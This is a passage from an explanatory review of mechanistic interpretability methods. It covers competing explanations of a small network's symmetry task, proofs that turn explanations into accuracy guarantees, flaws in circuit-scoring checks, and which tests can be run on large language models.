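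Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well. To test their coset account, Stander and colleagues changed the network so that it made negative values positive instead of setting them to zero. This should do no harm if only the difference between zero and non-zero matters. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹², which the matrix account doesn't predict.

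Wu and colleagues then studied the same task and found that each team had identified real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. In their own account, which includes both sets of observations, the network learns a small set of vectors that each rearrangement only shuffles, and its neurons compare pairs of these vectors.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account didn't apply, and got results in the same direction as before. A successful intervention is therefore only modest evidence for an explanation, although a failed one can be strong evidence against it.

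### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

For stronger evidence, Wu and colleagues converted each explanation into a proof that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. They used the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, then calculated how far the right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong answer in that copy and how much the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The idealised copy is exactly symmetric, so checking it on one input covers all 14,400.

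Across 100 trained networks, proofs based on the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0%, while proofs based on the account from Wu and colleagues guaranteed 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The guarantees from the second account were near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the networks with no guarantee differed from the proposed explanation. Among the 55% of all networks without a known difference, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof was too crude. The coset account got 0% even though it described the individual neurons accurately.

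*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this method. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have also applied it to modular addition, but they have had to write each proof by hand, which is the main obstacle to using it on larger models.

Other recent work shows that wrong explanations can easily pass weaker checks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each do the task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another. The number of explanations rose in larger networks and fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once.

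In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a standard way of scoring circuits in language models, which replaces the signals from the rest of the model and checks whether the output changes. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. The replacement signals seem to be part of the problem, because restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

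Some newer methods make such checks more rigorous. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calculates confidence intervals for the effects of interventions that remain valid even if researchers watch the results and choose further tests as they go. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. These guarantees establish how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, but not that a particular description of the circuit's algorithm is the only one that fits.

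### Which tests work for large language models

The developers of most large language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how many test questions are covered. The table shows which tests they can still run.

| Test | Possible without the training data? |
|---|---|
| 1. Symmetries on random weights | Yes, if the architecture is public |
| 2. Counting covered items | Only when the relevant facts are arbitrary and appear in the prompt |
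| 3. Separate scores | Only when the relevant facts are arbitrary and appear in the prompt |
| 4. Orbit-disjoint retraining | Only for data used in further training |
| 5. Random-encoder control | Yes, if the architecture is public |
| 6. Removing or adding the symmetry | Only in smaller models trained for the purpose |
| 7. Items where symmetry doesn't help | Yes for items where it gives the wrong answer; new items need arbitrary facts |
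| 8. Finding the mechanism | Yes, if the weights are public |

A tester can control coverage by putting all the relevant facts in the prompt, as in the algebra sequences that Todd and colleagues built for a small transformer. The symbols have to be arbitrary in each prompt because the model may have been trained on any familiar operation.

Comparing a trained model with a random-weight copy is most useful for testing claims about the model's internal activity. A language model with random weights can't answer questions, so beating it on a reasoning test proves little. But *Reason to Play* (2026) used the internal activity of openly available Qwen 3.5 models to predict brain activity in people playing video games. Copies with random weights did worse by a factor of 6.4 to 6.9, so the architecture alone couldn't account for the result.

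The mechanism is much harder to find in a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an analysis may find one computation that contributes to an answer and miss others. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only a single token (a word or word fragment), but an answer that involves reasoning can run to thousands. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries to make the task easier by training language models in which most weights are zero. Even in these models, the circuits it found did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a strict test that replaces every signal an explanation treats as irrelevant.
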